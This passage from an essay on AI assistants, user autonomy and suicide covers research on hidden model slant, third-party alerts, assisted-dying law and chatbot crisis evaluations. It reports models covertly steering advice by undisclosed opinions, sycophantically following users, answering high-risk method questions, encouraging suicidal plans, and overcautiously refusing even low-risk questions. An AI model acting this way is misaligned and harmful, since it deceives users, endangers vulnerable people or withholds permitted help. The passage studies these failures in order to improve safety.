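Each question produced a score *a* when the user leaned toward the model's position and a score *b* when the user leaned the other way. The average, (*a* + *b*)/2, measures the influence of the model's own position. Half the difference, (*a* − *b*)/2, measures how far the reply followed the user. A model that scores +4 and −4 has an average of 0 and a half-difference of 4, so it agrees with whoever is asking. A model that scores +3 and +1 has an average of 2 and a half-difference of 1, so it mostly gives its own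 view.

When the researchers asked for an argument, all six models argued either side at almost full strength, but in the hypothetical discussions they behaved very differently. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two of the open-weight models mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 leaned towards its own view, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict about 88 per cent of the time. When forced to choose, however, Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73 per cent of the policy questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 4 per cent.

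Across all topics in these discussions, the models criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46 per cent of the time when it opposed their own and 16 per cent of the time when it matched theirs. In 85 per cent of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had a view. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed one in 42 per cent of its critical replies and Grok 4.6 in 1 per cent.

The researchers could also examine the internal activity of the three open-weight models. One of them, Ministral, followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, yet a simple classifier could identify the side the model had picked from its activations with 88 per cent accuracy, against a baseline of 53 per cent. Pushing the activations the other way reversed the advice in two of the three models. This is good evidence that those two models' positions helped produce their advice.

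People can easily miss this kind of influence because they tend to judge neutrality by tone. The climber may not notice that the assistant has mentioned mostly dangers, just as the woman may not notice that she has heard only reasons to stay on her medicine. If the assistant had said it thought he shouldn't go, he could have discounted its opinion. Disagreeing openly can therefore be less intrusive than giving a neutral-sounding answer with a hidden slant.

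The study is a limited guide to self-regarding choices. Many of its questions were about policy or etiquette, each setting used one English template, and every user stated a leaning. A one-sided reply may also reflect an honest judgement that one side has better reasons. Pradhan and colleagues do not object to models having views, and they point out that always following the user is also a fault, because it leaves the user more confident without offering a new consideration. They want models to disclose when their own position is shaping advice, but accept that disclosure won't remove its influence.

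### Letting users choose how much pushback they get

Anderson and colleagues (August 2026) propose letting users choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the matter through with them, and a coach challenges them. Developers mostly train models on people's preferences between replies, which rewards answers that please people at the end of a turn. For example, someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals gets a soothing answer each time. Even if no single answer is wrong, weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation. Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one opt-in mode that it trains and tests on later outcomes, such as less regret and more progress towards the user's goals.

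Critics could call this paternalism, because somebody has to decide what counts as doing well. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode themselves and could overrule it or leave it at any time. When the assistant pushed back, it would briefly cite the user's stated goals or evidence as its reason. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and want someone to audit those too.

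The reply mostly succeeds on Dworkin's definition, since these users have consented. It is less convincing when the person changes their mind. Suppose the woman chooses the coach in January to help her keep taking her medicine, and in March she wants a concierge to help her stop. Letting her switch respects what she wants now but defeats much of the purpose of her earlier choice. Letting her switch is probably right, unless her illness changed her mind. Also, most users will never open the settings to opt in, so the developer will still decide how much the assistant argues with them.

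A user can choose how much an AI system pushes back on their decisions only when those decisions concern their own affairs. For example, a parent can't waive questions about their child's treatment by asking the system to act like a concierge.

### Contacting someone else

Alerting a third person is the most intrusive response because the user can't undo it by ignoring the reply. Therapists in the United States have had to decide when to do this since the 1970s. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) recounts the case that began this, in which a patient told his doctors at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They told the campus police, who released him after he promised to stay away from her, and he later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person once they know, or should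 know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. By Lior's count, 29 states now impose a duty to warn or protect, another 17 allow but don't require therapists to disclose a threat, and four have no such rule.

The duty arises from danger to somebody else, so it fits Mill's principle and does not support reporting the climber to his sister. Lior suggests that courts could place a similar duty on AI companies, and perhaps extend it to self-harm. Such a duty would be hard to carry out because even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, many violent conversations name no victim, and false alarms would be common with so many users.

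OpenAI has had to revise its threshold for reporting users to the police. In June 2025 it banned a user's account for violating its policies but did not report it, because it found no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then took her own life. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, means and time. Under the new criteria it would have reported the account.

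The company treated danger to the user differently. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another way to get help to a user in danger, which the company began offering adults in May 2026. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If an automated system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then aim to review the case within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that doesn't quote the chat. Either person can end the arrangement.

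This is much easier to defend than an alert to someone the company picked, because the user has agreed to it in advance. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) illustrates the need for it, describing a 29-year-old woman who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot before her death, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. But an opt-in feature protects only people who find it and turn it on. *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that someone in crisis may struggle to set it up.

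For teenagers, the parent usually receives the alert. OpenAI already notified parents with linked accounts in some high-risk situations, and in August it extended the alerts to eating disorders (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). In July 2026, Meta promised to alert parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if their teenager discusses suicide or self-harm with Meta AI (*Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*). Meta is also developing a way to alert first responders when anyone appears to be at imminent risk of suicide. According to Bell's *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (2026), Meta brought parent alerts to Facebook in October.

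These alerts may not work as parents expect. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. They openly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for a few minutes to an hour, and no parent's account received an alert. Testing over several weeks produced four alerts, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure. The Institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Some test accounts had been linked for longer, so the delay cannot explain every missing alert, but four alerts are too few to show what triggers them.

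Better detection would strengthen the privacy objection, because a company must monitor conversations to send alerts. An AI company may hold medical, legal and romantic confidences from millions of people, far more than any therapist does. Lior warns that a broad duty could encourage surveillance that governments might misuse, or could tempt companies to stop monitoring so that they have nothing to report. Lior prefers a duty limited to conversations that automated systems flag as dangerous, and thinks the weaker norms of confidentiality online make it easier to justify. That last argument is doubtful. People may tell a chatbot what they would not tell a friend precisely because they expect nobody else to find out, and some will stop if they come to expect alerts.

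False alarms also do more harm in some homes than in others. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* reports that OpenAI has defended its parent alerts by arguing that an occasional false alarm is better than silence. But one character the Youth AI Safety Institute invented for its test was a 14-year-old girl who lived with an abusive father, and even a correct alert could be dangerous for her. In 2025 OpenAI was exploring whether to let teenagers name a trusted contact, with parental oversight. A girl in her position would need to do this without her father knowing.

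## Suicide and assisted dying

Most of these alerts concern suicide, the subject on which developers defer to their users least. Mill and Feinberg would allow that only if a wish to die usually fails one of the two checks, either because the choice is not really the person's own or because the death would wrong somebody else. Many such wishes do fail, but not all of them, and some jurisdictions now let certain people end their lives with a doctor's help. (Anyone in the United States or Canada who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour. In the UK and Ireland, Samaritans answer on 116 123.)

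### How settled the wish to die is

In 1978 the public health researcher Richard Seiden published a follow-up of 515 people who had been stopped from taking their own lives at the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes. His figures suggest that few went on to take their own lives somewhere else, although opponents of a barrier at the bridge had argued that anyone stopped there would.

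Hospital follow-ups also show that most people who harmed themselves did not die by suicide during the years studied, though their risk was far above everyone else's. *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* (Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell, 2014) drew on 177 papers about people who had sought medical care after harming themselves. It estimated that 1.6 per cent died by suicide within a year, 3.9 per cent within five years and 4.2 per cent within ten. About 16 per cent harmed themselves again, without dying, in the first year. A Swedish study, *Risk of suicide after suicide attempt according to coexisting psychiatric disorder*, cites older research that found higher rates of suicide, from 7 to 13 per cent over follow-ups of 5 to 37 years.

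The decision to attempt suicide is often very quick. In *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients at a hospital in Innsbruck within three days of an attempt. Nearly half said they made the attempt within ten minutes of first thinking of suicide in that episode, and three-quarters said they acted within ten minutes of deciding. In India, Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues found a median of 30 minutes for the whole process in *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, with the middle half of patients reporting between 5 minutes and two hours.

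These figures describe only one episode. Two-thirds of the Innsbruck patients had attempted suicide before, so the idea was not new to them. A longer process also doesn't show that a choice is freer. The Innsbruck patients who took longer had a stronger intent to die, but in the Indian sample, those who took more than two hours were more likely than the rest to have a mood disorder and less likely to have been intoxicated. Feinberg's standard counts both illness and intoxication as impairing a choice.

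Suicidal thoughts also rise and fall. In *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation*, 54 people who had recently attempted suicide rated their suicidal thoughts four times a day for 28 days. About a third of the ratings differed from the previous one by at least one standard deviation, which is a large change over a few hours. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of 23 studies of this kind, also found that suicidal thoughts vary a great deal over time.

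Many people who attempt suicide still want to live when they act. *Ambivalence model of suicidality*, a 2024 guide to treatment, notes that some people push their doubts aside before an attempt without resolving them. *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients* (2026) reports interviews with 15 people who had survived an attempt, 12 of whom described a sudden decision. Eleven felt anxious, sad and stressed after deciding, and two felt relief. One recalled that the doubts had gone quiet but the fear had remained.

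All of this suggests that a wish to die is often not voluntary enough, in Feinberg's sense, for an act that nobody can undo. However, none of these researchers could interview the people who died. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*, which used Thailand's national surveillance data, counted 1,680 deaths among 3,324 recorded first attempts. The true share is probably lower, since surveillance misses many attempts that people survive, but a study of survivors can still leave out many deaths. The people who die may well have been surer that they wanted to. Nicolau-Subires, Irigoyen-Otiñano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Factors for First-Attempt Suicide Fatalities* that people who die at a first attempt may differ from those who die after earlier ones.

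The follow-ups also have weaknesses. Carroll and colleagues included people who harmed themselves with no wish to die, which makes the later death rate lower than it would be for suicide attempts alone. Seiden's 515 people were in a public place where somebody could reach them, and some may have hesitated because they were unsure. Many survivors also received treatment, so their survival does not show what they would have done without it. Finally, people who are still alive ten years later may not be glad that they survived.

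### Delaying everybody without judging anybody

If many suicidal crises pass within hours, the short delay that soft paternalism allows may be enough to save a life, and nobody has to decide first whether the person is competent. A bridge barrier, for example, delays both a person in a ten-minute crisis and one who has considered suicide for years, without implying that either is ill.

*Ambivalence model of suicidality* counts restricting access to lethal means among the most effective ways to prevent suicide. The evidence for short-term benefits is better than the evidence for long-term ones. *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture* (Beezhold, Porter and colleagues, 2025) cites an international review that found short-term benefits in some studies but did not examine whether they lasted. It also cites a Finnish study of 43 years of data in which other methods gradually became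 more common after restrictions.

A model that never gives out information on methods works much like a barrier, and this is the best defence of OpenAI's ban on enabling self-harm. The model cannot tell a brief crisis from a settled choice, and under the ban it does not have to. The defence does not extend to a model that refuses to talk about suicide at all, because a barrier does not stop people from talking. In Innsbruck, more than three-quarters of the patients had been in contact with somebody, usually a partner, relative or friend, between the first thought of suicide and the attempt, and a quarter of those patients said outright that they wanted to die.

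### The case for treating suicide as the person's own choice

The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, a longtime critic of his own profession, argued in *Fatal Freedom* (1999) that suicide is a moral decision and not a symptom, and that the state has no more business preventing it by force than it has dictating other moral decisions. He objected to coercion, above all locking people up in hospital to keep them alive, but not to persuasion or to help that a person wants.

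Szasz's position depends on his claim that mental illness is a myth. Mill did not believe that, and he would have let bystanders restrain a delirious man. If depression can distort judgement in a similar way, Mill's exception for delirium may cover many suicidal people, and Szasz can object only by denying that the illness exists.

Defenders of rational suicide make a more modest claim that is harder to reject. They accept that illness causes many suicides but hold that some people choose death for good reasons while thinking clearly. In a 1975 essay, the philosopher Richard Brandt compared the decision to a choice between possible futures. On his account, suicide is rational if a person would still prefer to die now after accurately assessing every other future and weighing their later desires as well as their present ones. He explained that people get this wrong because depression makes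 good outcomes seem less likely than they are, and present pain keeps them from considering that their desires can change. This is one of the best arguments for waiting, although Brandt thought that some suicides pass his test.

In the 1990s, the psychologist James Werth proposed criteria that clinicians could use to judge whether a decision to die by suicide is rational. The person's condition should offer no hope of improvement, the choice should be free of pressure, and the person should have reached it through a sound process, which includes talking to a mental health professional and considering the effect on others. Someone messaging an AI assistant about suicide late at night has rarely gone through such a process.

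But some suicidal people have planned for a long time. In *Representing suicide*, an interview study of suicidal experience, participants described a process of decisions that went back a long way, often after services had let them down. The researchers warn against explaining suicidal thoughts only by something wrong with the person's mind. *Eight 'truths' about suicide* (2024) also distinguishes deaths that seem impulsive from those that were clearly premeditated. Planning shows persistence, which is some evidence that a choice is a person's own, but a depressed person can plan carefully while falsely believing that nothing will ever improve.

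Critics also accuse doctors of circular reasoning: they say that a man lacks capacity because he wants to die, and then disregard his wish to die because he lacks capacity. He cannot argue against this, because doctors take his insistence as further evidence that he is ill. The reasoning also breaks the rule in the Mental Capacity Act that an unwise decision does not by itself prove incapacity. English courts do not reason this way about treatment. A judge allowed the man in Broadmoor to refuse an amputation, even though his surgeon thought there was a strong chance he would die without it.

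One clinical reply is that most people who die by suicide had a mental disorder, according to interviews with their relatives and doctors. But those interviewed already know that the person died by suicide, which may affect what they remember, and many people with depression can still make decisions competently.

A better reply is that a clinician can look for evidence other than the wish itself. Has the person slept? Did the wish begin last night, after a row? Can the person imagine any change that would make life worth living, and say why it won't happen? Answers to these questions could show that the wish is considered as well as that it is not, so the reasoning is no longer circular. NICE's *Self-harm* (2022), the guideline that English health workers know as NG225, tells professionals to check for concerns about capacity after someone has harmed themselves. That instruction would be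 pointless if self-harm settled the question. (NICE is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England.)

Feinberg replied that a choice to die can be voluntary, but because it is so final and so often the product of a passing state, others may presume it is not voluntary until they have evidence that it is. The burden of proof is reversed for the climber, whose choice others should presume is voluntary. Feinberg's presumption about the choice to die is an honest basis for delay, but anyone who delays must take seriously any evidence that the choice is voluntary.

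An assistant can rarely collect that evidence, so it should keep to the presumption. It should not tell users that wanting to die proves they are ill, because this is false for some of them, and others will have heard it from people who then stopped listening.

### What a suicide does to other people

Cerel and colleagues, in *How Many People Are Exposed to Suicide?* (2019), calculated from a telephone survey of 1,736 adults that each suicide exposes 135 people. This count includes everyone who knew the person, even colleagues and neighbours who may have been saddened but not harmed. It is better supported than the earlier claim that each suicide leaves six people behind, which writers repeated for decades with little evidence. The Centre for Suicide Prevention's *How many people are affected by one suicide?* gives a range of 15 to 30 for a narrower group.

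A suicide can severely affect people who were close to the person who died. In *Suicide bereavement in the UK*, McDonnell, Flynn and colleagues (2022) surveyed 7,158 people bereaved or affected by suicide. Of these, 77 per cent reported a major impact on their lives, and half reported mental or physical health problems that they linked to the death. The people most affected were probably the most likely to respond, so these percentages may not hold for everyone bereaved by suicide.

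Such a survey also cannot separate the effects of suicide from those of any sudden death. *Bereavement by suicide as a risk factor for suicide attempt* (Pitman, Osborn and colleagues, 2016) compared suicide with other sudden deaths among 3,432 staff and students at British universities and colleges, aged 18 to 40, who had unexpectedly lost someone close.

| How the other person died | People in the group | Attempted suicide after the death |
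|---|---|---|
| Sudden natural causes | 2,106 | 5% |
| Accident, homicide or another unnatural cause | 712 | 6% |
| Suicide | 614 | 9% |

After adjusting for earlier attempts, depression and other differences, Pitman and colleagues found that the odds of a bereaved person attempting suicide were 1.65 times as high after a suicide as after a sudden natural death. The difference between suicide and other unnatural deaths was not statistically significant, so part of the effect may come from any violent loss. When they also adjusted for how stigmatised people felt, the odds ratio fell to 1.11 and was no longer significant. If stigma explains most of the difference, some of the harm comes from neighbours and friends who avoid the bereaved, and a community could reduce it. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the people the study tried to reach responded, about four-fifths of the participants were women, and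 a single survey cannot establish cause.

Whether such losses justify interference depends on who suffers them. A dependent child stays on the list at every step of the procedure for deciding whether an act concerns only the user, as the climber's children did. The climber exposed his children to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing their father, whereas the death a suicidal parent intends would make the loss certain. Under Mill's test of a "distinct and assignable obligation," the parent's act is not self-regarding.

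Adult siblings and friends may grieve just as deeply, but by Feinberg's definition the death does not wrong them unless the person owed them something in particular. Their grief is a reason for concern and persuasion, but not for force. If it were, relatives could force a dying woman to accept one more round of chemotherapy because they were not ready to lose her.

Courts have been reluctant to limit a competent parent's control over her own body, even for her children's sake. In 1989 Florida's Supreme Court upheld the right of a mother of two young children to refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, although doctors thought she might die. Her refusal differed from suicide because she did not want to die, but the ruling shows that a duty to one's children does not automatically override that control. This makes little practical difference to an AI assistant, because doubts about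 whether the choice is voluntary already justify everything the assistant can do.

The effects on others matter more when deciding what an assistant should say. An assistant would do better to ask who a suicidal man trusts, and whether that person could be with him tonight, than to tell him how badly his family would suffer. Many suicidal people already believe that they are a burden. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, published in April 2025, describes a fictional patient and lists this feeling as something that could make him more likely to act, and his close relationship with his brother as something that protects him.

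### Why sorting people by risk works badly

To avoid these arguments by responding to each user according to their risk of dying, a developer would need to predict that risk accurately. Franklin and colleagues, in *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), combined 365 studies that had followed people over time and found that prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved in fifty years of research. Few of the studies had tested several risk factors together, and the researchers hoped that machine learning would predict better by combining them.

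NICE tells professionals not to use scales, or categories of low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or decide who gets treatment. It says they should ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict* includes in the research supporting this advice a 2017 study in which most scales did no better than the judgement of the clinician or the patient.

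NHS England calls fixed risk categories "unacceptable." By its figures, 17 people die by suicide in the UK every day. Five of them are in contact with mental health services, and staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact.

That last figure is shocking, but it doesn't show that risk ratings are uninformative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service rates 9,500 patients as low risk and 500 as high risk, and that eight people in the first group and two in the second die by suicide. Most of the deaths are in the low-risk group, but a patient in the high-risk group is almost five times as likely to die. The ratings are still a bad basis for deciding whom to help, because a service that helped only the high-risk group would miss eight of the ten people who died. Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, argue that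 NICE considered very little evidence and drew conclusions that were too strong. Their criticism is stronger against the claim that prediction is useless than against the advice not to ration care by risk category.

A more basic difficulty is that suicide is rare. Beezhold and colleagues report that among the psychiatric patients at highest risk, only two or three in 100 die by suicide in the following year. The proportion would be far smaller among users of a general assistant. The UK's suicide rate was 11.4 per 100,000 in 2023. At that rate, about 114 in a million users would die by suicide in a year. If a classifier flagged 5 per cent of the million, including half of the 114, it would flag 50,000 people. Of these, 57 would die by suicide, or about one in 880. The classifier would miss the other 57. Better models can improve these numbers, but the base rate would be the same.

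Suicidal thoughts change rapidly, which makes risk even harder to judge. A correct judgement at noon may be wrong by evening, so an assistant with a memory should not store either "low risk" or "high risk" as a fact about a user. If a user talked about suicide in March and asks for a pasta recipe in June, the assistant should treat it as an ordinary request for a recipe.

An assistant can still decide when to respond urgently based on what the user has disclosed, without forecasting what they will do. A woman who writes that she intends to die tonight, for example, has stated a present danger. The assistant can also offer ordinary kindness and information about support to everyone who mentions suicidal thoughts, without first estimating who deserves it. It should not treat a denial as proof of safety, since NHS England warns that people may deny suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear.

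NHS England also explains what to do instead of scoring people. Asking openly about suicide does not give anyone the idea, and an open question about what is on the person's mind works better than "Can you keep yourself safe?", which places the whole burden on them. The practitioner and the patient then work out what makes the danger worse and what eases it, and write a safety plan. One common version lists, in order, the person's warning signs, things they can do alone, company that might distract them, people they could ask for help, professional contacts and ways to make their surroundings safer.

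An assistant could help somebody write such a plan, but NHS England wrote its guidance for trained practitioners who can see the patient again. NICE's advice for non-clinicians is closer to what an assistant can do, though chatbots may not do it well. NICE advises teachers and other non-clinicians to treat the person with respect and compassion, deal with urgent physical needs, seek professional advice and make sure the person knows where to find support.

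### Assisted dying in three jurisdictions

Under assisted dying laws, a person who wants to die can still have the capacity to make that choice. Doctors must establish in each case that the person wants to die and is choosing freely. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act came into force in 1997, the Netherlands' law in 2002 and Canada's in 2016. These laws differ most over whether the person must already be dying.

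| | Oregon | Canada | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 or over | 18 or over | 12 or over, with a role for parents until 18; separate rules for younger children |
| Medical condition | Terminal illness likely to cause death within six months | Serious and incurable condition, advanced and irreversible decline, and intolerable suffering | Unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement |
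| Mental illness alone | Does not qualify | Excluded; a 2024 Act set the exclusion to end on 17 March 2027 | Can qualify |
| Who must agree | Two doctors | Two independent doctors or nurse practitioners | The doctor, after consulting an independent doctor who has seen the patient |
| Minimum wait | Ordinarily 15 days between two spoken requests, with an exception for patients likely to die sooner | None if death is reasonably foreseeable; otherwise 90 days for the assessment | None fixed by law |
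| Residence | Not required since 2023 | Must qualify for publicly funded health care in Canada | Not required by law |

All three laws have safeguards that resemble the check on voluntariness. An Oregon patient must also make a written request before two witnesses, and the doctor must explain alternatives such as hospice care and pain control. If either doctor suspects that a mental disorder is impairing the patient's judgement, a specialist must assess the patient first. In Canada, a patient whose death is not foreseeable must be told about services that might relieve the suffering and must seriously consider them. Dutch doctors report every case to a regional committee, which reviews it afterwards. Patients can change their minds at any point.

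Such safeguards may not reliably detect impaired judgement. Linda Ganzini and colleagues (2008) assessed 58 people in Oregon who had asked for help to die, and 15 of them met the criteria for depression. Three of the 18 patients who received a prescription were depressed, while the other 12 depressed patients never received one. Oregon's doctors refer only a handful of patients a year for psychiatric assessment. Depression does not prove incapacity, so the study cannot show that the three should have been refused.

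In Canada, the harder worry is that people's circumstances may pressure them into choosing death. Someone disabled and poor may ask to die partly because they cannot get decent housing or care. Their choice may be informed and steady, and no one has threatened them, but better support might have changed it. In 2025 the United Nations committee on disability rights urged Canada to stop offering assisted dying to people who are not near death. Supporters of the law answer that refusing these people would take away a choice without improving their care.

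The Dutch law is the most permissive on mental illness. In 2024 the review committees received 9,958 reports, 219 of which involved mainly psychiatric suffering. Doctors in these cases are expected to consult an independent psychiatrist. Szasz would have objected to all three systems because he thought such laws gave doctors the power to approve some people's deaths and forbid others', when the decision belonged to the person alone.

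### Answering a terminally ill adult

Suppose a woman in Portland writes that she has pancreatic cancer and that her oncologist expects her to live about four months. She asks whether she qualifies under Oregon's law and how long the process takes.

Her message mentions ending her life, and a model that reacts to such words might reply with only a crisis line. That intervention would be mistaken and particularly hurtful, because she has asked about a lawful medical procedure and the wait makes time important to her. The reply would also teach her that she cannot discuss her death with the assistant, which may be a loss if she later becomes frightened or depressed.

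A good reply first tells her that, from what she has said, she probably qualifies if two doctors confirm her prognosis and her ability to decide. The assistant can then explain the two spoken requests, the written request and the usual 15-day wait, which doctors may shorten for someone likely to die sooner. It should add that doctors and hospitals may decline to take part, so she may want to ask her oncologist soon, and that asking doesn't commit her to anything. The reply should also mention palliative care, because it could change her decision and the law requires her doctor to discuss it. The assistant should make clear that she can have palliative care whatever she decides, without implying that she should have wanted it instead.

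The assistant can leave out anything about drugs or doses, because she does not need that information to understand the law, and the prescribing doctor will explain what she has to know. If she asks, the assistant can tell her that it is leaving this out and why.

The assistant could then ask how she is coping. Ganzini's findings make this a reasonable question, and a friend would ask it anyway. But she should not have to answer before she gets her information. The assistant does not need to assess her capacity itself, because two doctors, and sometimes a psychiatrist, will do so before anything irreversible happens.

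Some details would change the response. If she writes that she can't wait for the doctors and means to act tonight, she is describing a crisis, and her illness does not make it less serious. She may be in pain that a hospice nurse could treat within hours. If her son asks how to persuade her to apply, the assistant should explain that the request has to be hers and decline to help him pressure her. If she says she feels she is too much of a burden on her family, the assistant can still explain the law, but it should also ask whether anyone has told her this.

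A physically healthy man of 30 might ask the same legal question. The assistant should tell him that he does not qualify in Oregon, since refusing to discuss the law would not protect him. It should also ask what led him to look this up. He may be writing an essay, but if he says that he wants to die, the assistant should give him the response any suicidal person needs, which does not include a list of countries with looser rules.

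Where the law forbids assisted dying, an AI assistant should plainly tell a dying person so and explain which options are lawful. In many countries these include refusing treatment, stating in advance which treatments they would refuse, and receiving strong pain relief. The assistant should also look up the current law wherever it can, because a model that relies on its training may give outdated rules. Oregon dropped its residence rule only in 2023, and Canada has more than once postponed the date for extending eligibility to people whose only condition is a mental illness.

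## How chatbots respond to suicidal users

In the best-known early test of how chatbots respond to questions about suicide, McBain and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 questions and asked 13 psychiatrists and clinical psychologists to rate how risky each one was. They then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, which produced 9,000 replies. 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds* reports that they did this in October 2024, so the results describe models that developers have since replaced.

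### Why the middle of the scale went wrong

The chatbots largely agreed with the clinicians at both ends of the scale. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, ChatGPT and Claude answered the very-low-risk questions every time, and all three chatbots declined to answer the very-high-risk ones. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions* reports that when they declined, they typically suggested a professional, a friend or a crisis line. At the levels in between, the replies did not become more cautious as the risk rose.

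One likely reason is that a question's wording makes the risk clear only in extreme cases. Someone who asks which state has the highest suicide rate wants a statistic, and someone who asks how to make sure of dying wants instructions. But one of the high-risk questions was which of a group of methods kills most often. It looks like a request for a statistic, and a public health student might ask it, but the answer could help someone choose a method. McBain said in Harvard's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025) that ChatGPT answered it all 100 times. Gemini generally didn't answer any of the questions, even the low-risk ones. ChatGPT may have reacted to the question's form and Gemini to its subject, neither of which is a good guide to danger.

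The middle of the scale also mixes two kinds of danger. In one medium-risk prompt, the user discloses suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. The danger there comes from the user's state, and a good reply doesn't add to it. McBain and colleagues recorded whether each chatbot answered directly, but a person asking for advice needs a direct answer, while giving one to someone asking about methods is a mistake.

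Other early tests found errors in both directions. In one test that the review describes, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini underestimated the risk for veterans in the most acute danger and overestimated it for those in the least danger. GPT-4o recommended hospital for all the veterans.

### Signs of distress in ordinary conversations

People often mention their troubles in passing while asking for something else. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested whether models detect these remarks. With three mental health support workers in London, they wrote a conversation in which a young person sends 21 messages asking for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. They then added five remarks that pointed to depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In the depression version, the user mentions avoiding people,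 poor concentration, little appetite, low motivation and bad sleep.

No single remark amounts to a crisis, but the support workers thought that together the remarks called for at least a gentle suggestion to get support, and in most versions for something firmer. In some conversations all five remarks came in the last message, and in others one came in every fifth message. Another model graded the final reply on a five-step scale from ignoring the distress to dealing with it before the task. The researchers collected more than 7,400 conversations in June and July 2026.

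| Model | Met the support workers' standard, remarks together | Met it, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

GPT-5.5 suggested support in 71 per cent of conversations where the user's distressed remarks were spread out, but usually too faintly for the support workers. The workers expected almost the same response whether the remarks were close together or far apart. Grok 4.3 completely ignored the distress in 57 per cent of the conversations with spread-out remarks, compared with 1 per cent when the remarks came together.

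Deference may be part of the explanation. Peart and colleagues point out that OpenAI tells its models never to override what the user has asked for, while Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information the user would want. A model that assumes the user wants only a recipe would be less likely to bring up the bad sleep. The experiment can't confirm this, because the models differ in many other ways and both Claude models also did worse when the remarks were spread out. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning and left out the instructions and safety filters that companies add to their apps, so ChatGPT may do better than GPT-5.5 did here.

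### Conversations with users in crisis

The support workers' remarks stopped short of suicidal intent. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested how chatbots respond when the intent is explicit. The team, from a Singapore government agency and the research group FAR.AI, had a language model play six suicidal characters, including teenagers and an elderly widow. The model held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with public chatbots, including companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance. The character was thinking about suicide in half of the conversations and planning it in the other half.

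A second model, GPT-5.4, flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour in the replies, such as agreeing that life was hopeless, glorifying suicide or advancing the plan. It also judged whether each chatbot had recognised how serious the danger was.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful flags | Danger fully recognised, user thinking about suicide | Danger fully recognised, user planning it |
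|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 100.0% | 96.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 100.0% | 70.0% |
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85.0–92.5% | 61.7–88.3% | 16.7–28.3% |

Replika, the other companion app, drew five or more flags in 76.7 per cent of its conversations. Character.AI's worst result came from a character presented as a therapist, which did slightly worse than one presented as a bully.

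Grok 4.3 fully recognised the danger in 85 per cent of its conversations and still behaved harmfully in most of them. Missing the signs and encouraging suicide are therefore separate failures, and a developer who fixes the first may not fix the second. When the user went from thinking about suicide to planning it, the share of GPT-5.5's conversations with five or more flags fell from 23.3 to 10 per cent, while Grok's rose from 65 to 100 per cent.

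These percentages depend heavily on the model that judged the replies. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the flags, but not the model's individual verdicts, and two of them rejected the definition of "substituting professional care". One reply can also collect several flags, so two or three bad replies may be enough to reach five flags. The difference between Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 is probably too large for these problems to explain, but they might explain the difference between Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

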